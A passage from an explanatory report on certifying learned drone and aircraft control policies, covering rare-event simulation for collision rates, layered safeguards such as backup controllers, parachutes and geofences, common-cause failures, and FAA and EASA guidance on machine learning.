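The software first simulates 1,000 flights. About 100 come within 5 metres of an obstacle, and the software saves the state of each at that moment. It then starts 1,000 new flights from these saved states with new random gusts, saves the states of those that come within 3 metres, and repeats the process at smaller distances down to contact. In total it simulates 6,000 flights, most of them only in part. Ordinary simulation would produce an average of one collision per million flights.

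If every stage has the same N flights and the stages behave independently, the relative standard error of the estimate is about

√( Σ (1 − p_i) / (p_i N) ),

where p_i is the probability of stage i. In the example, this is 23%. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million flights for the same precision.

A 95% certificate is harder to get than a good estimate. If the flights in each stage were independent and started from the right mix of states, one could apply the exact binomial bound to each stage and divide the 5% error probability among the six. With 100 successes in 1,000 flights in each stage, each stage probability would be at most 12.5%, and their product at most 3.8 in a million. But many of the restarted flights share an ancestor, so they are not independent. If all the flights in the last stage descend from two early ones, a thousand of them provide little more information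 than two.

Repeating the whole procedure solves the independence problem, because separate repetitions share no ancestors. If the levels are fixed in advance, each repetition gives an estimate that is correct on average, but the usual confidence interval for the mean of these estimates is only approximate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a strict bound, but with 100 repetitions it adds 12 percentage points to the estimate, which makes it useless for a rate of one in a million. The result is therefore an approximate confidence statement about the simulated drone.

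Even the approximate interval can be misleading if some collisions do not follow the chosen stages. For example, a frozen camera image might make the drone turn into a wall from 6 metres away without first passing close to any obstacle. Such collisions are no more common in flights from the saved states than in ordinary flights, and a typical repetition would miss them all.

The simulation gap also matters more at these low rates, because errors in the stages multiply. If each of the six stages has a probability of 0.15 in reality instead of the 0.1 found in simulation, the collision probability is about 11 times as high. A thousand real flights could check the first two stages, since about 100 would reach the first level and 10 the second. Only one would be likely to reach the third, so the last three stages would remain unchecked.

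### Adding layers of protection

A drone's policy can fail occasionally if other safeguards prevent most failures from killing anyone. Suppose a delivery drone flies over a suburb where 1,000 people per square kilometre are outdoors, and its learned policy on its own would cause at most one collision in 100 five-minute flights. A backup controller monitors the policy and brakes before a collision. If the backup fails, a parachute slows the fall enough to prevent a death.

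| Layer | Assumed limit | Cumulative rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Policy heads for a collision | 1% of five-minute flights | 0.12 |
| Backup controller fails to prevent it | 1% of those cases | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Parachute fails | 10% of the remaining cases | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Falling drone kills someone | 0.005 deaths per crash | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The result meets SORA's target of 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. If the team divides the 5% error probability equally among the first three rows, it needs 408 flights in which the policy never heads for a collision, 408 tests in which the backup always works, and 39 successful parachute deployments. The flights take 34 hours in total. Without the backup and the parachute, the team would need 15,000 crash-free hours to show that the drone crashes at most once in 5,000 hours.

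The last row also depends on where the drone crashes, so the team needs a *geofence*, software that keeps the drone inside a permitted area. Suppose a nearby crowd has 50,000 people per square kilometre, so a crash there would kill 0.25 people on average. If 1% of the crashes without a working parachute happen in the crowd, the total is about 9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, still within the target, but if 2% do, it rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. EASA therefore makes containment a separate step of the SORA process, with stricter requirements when crowds gather within a kilometre of the operation.

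The multiplication is valid only if each number is a conditional probability. The second row has to be the backup's failure rate *in the situations where the policy has failed*:

P(both fail) = P(policy fails) · P(backup fails | policy has failed).

Suppose the policy and the backup use the same camera, and a fifth of the policy's failures happen because low sun blinds it. The backup then fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the others, or 20.8% in total. The death rate rises from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 12 times the target. Even if the sun causes only one in 50 of the policy's failures, the rate is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Testing the backup in cloudy weather would not reveal the problem, however many times the team repeated the test.

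The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include a sensor that supplies several systems, a loss of power, and a shared mistake in the requirements. A spring-opened parachute with its own battery and trigger is therefore easier to justify as an independent safeguard than one that the flight computer has to release.

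In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. Without assuming independent failures, they show that the probability of both failing is at most the main system's failure probability times the probability that the backup is imperfect. A perfect backup never fails, so it does not matter which situations are hard for the main system. This bound suits a learned policy with a simple geofence, if someone can justify a probability that the geofence is imperfect. The claim of perfection must also cover the geofence's position data, because correct software with a wrong position can still let the drone escape.

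A remote pilot is another possible layer, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. In a 2026 discussion paper on AI, EASA warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough without suitable training, alerts and means of taking over.

### What regulators accept for learned functions

Neither the FAA nor EASA currently treats a low measured failure rate as sufficient for a learned function in a certified aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the two agencies from the perspective of aircraft and equipment manufacturers. EASA writes general guidance first, while the FAA starts from individual applications.

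Both agencies use *design assurance levels*, which set how rigorous the development must be. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only outside levels A and B, and only if the manufacturer trained the model before deployment on examples with known correct answers. A policy that learned by trial and error to fly a passenger aircraft, and could crash it, meets neither condition.

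EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published the first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It has also put a new version of its technical guidance, which does cover reinforcement learning, out for consultation.

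Statistical bounds have a place in this guidance. EASA asks for quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs, which a PAC-Bayes bound provides. It also asks for tests on independent data that represent actual operations, which is the purpose of fresh runs. But a manufacturer must also document the training data, explain the model's behaviour to a suitable degree, and show that the onboard version behaves like the trained one.

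The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to begin with less critical functions and to gain experience with drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and will start with learned systems. PAC-NMPC would probably count as learned, because it does not retrain its networks in flight, although it does compute new plans.

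In the FAA's first example, Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is level D because a bad recommendation has little effect on safety. The company described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the function meets the existing rules. The FAA did not exempt the network from those rules even though it is only a small part of a larger system.

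In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed properties that manufacturers should specify and demonstrate for each trained model. They include the expected error, a statistical level of confidence, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. A certificate from fresh runs addresses the first two directly. It provides little information about sensitivity and covers only the conditions sampled in those runs.

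Both agencies expect an industry standard to provide common ground. A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE is writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then planned to publish the standard in June 2026. As of October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

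The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's focus on the development process, because the agency wants more evidence about the finished model. This favours tests of a frozen policy. The committee plans a separate report, targeted for 30 June 2027, on what the standard lacks for policies trained by reinforcement learning, such as the one that guided the small aeroplane in 2026.
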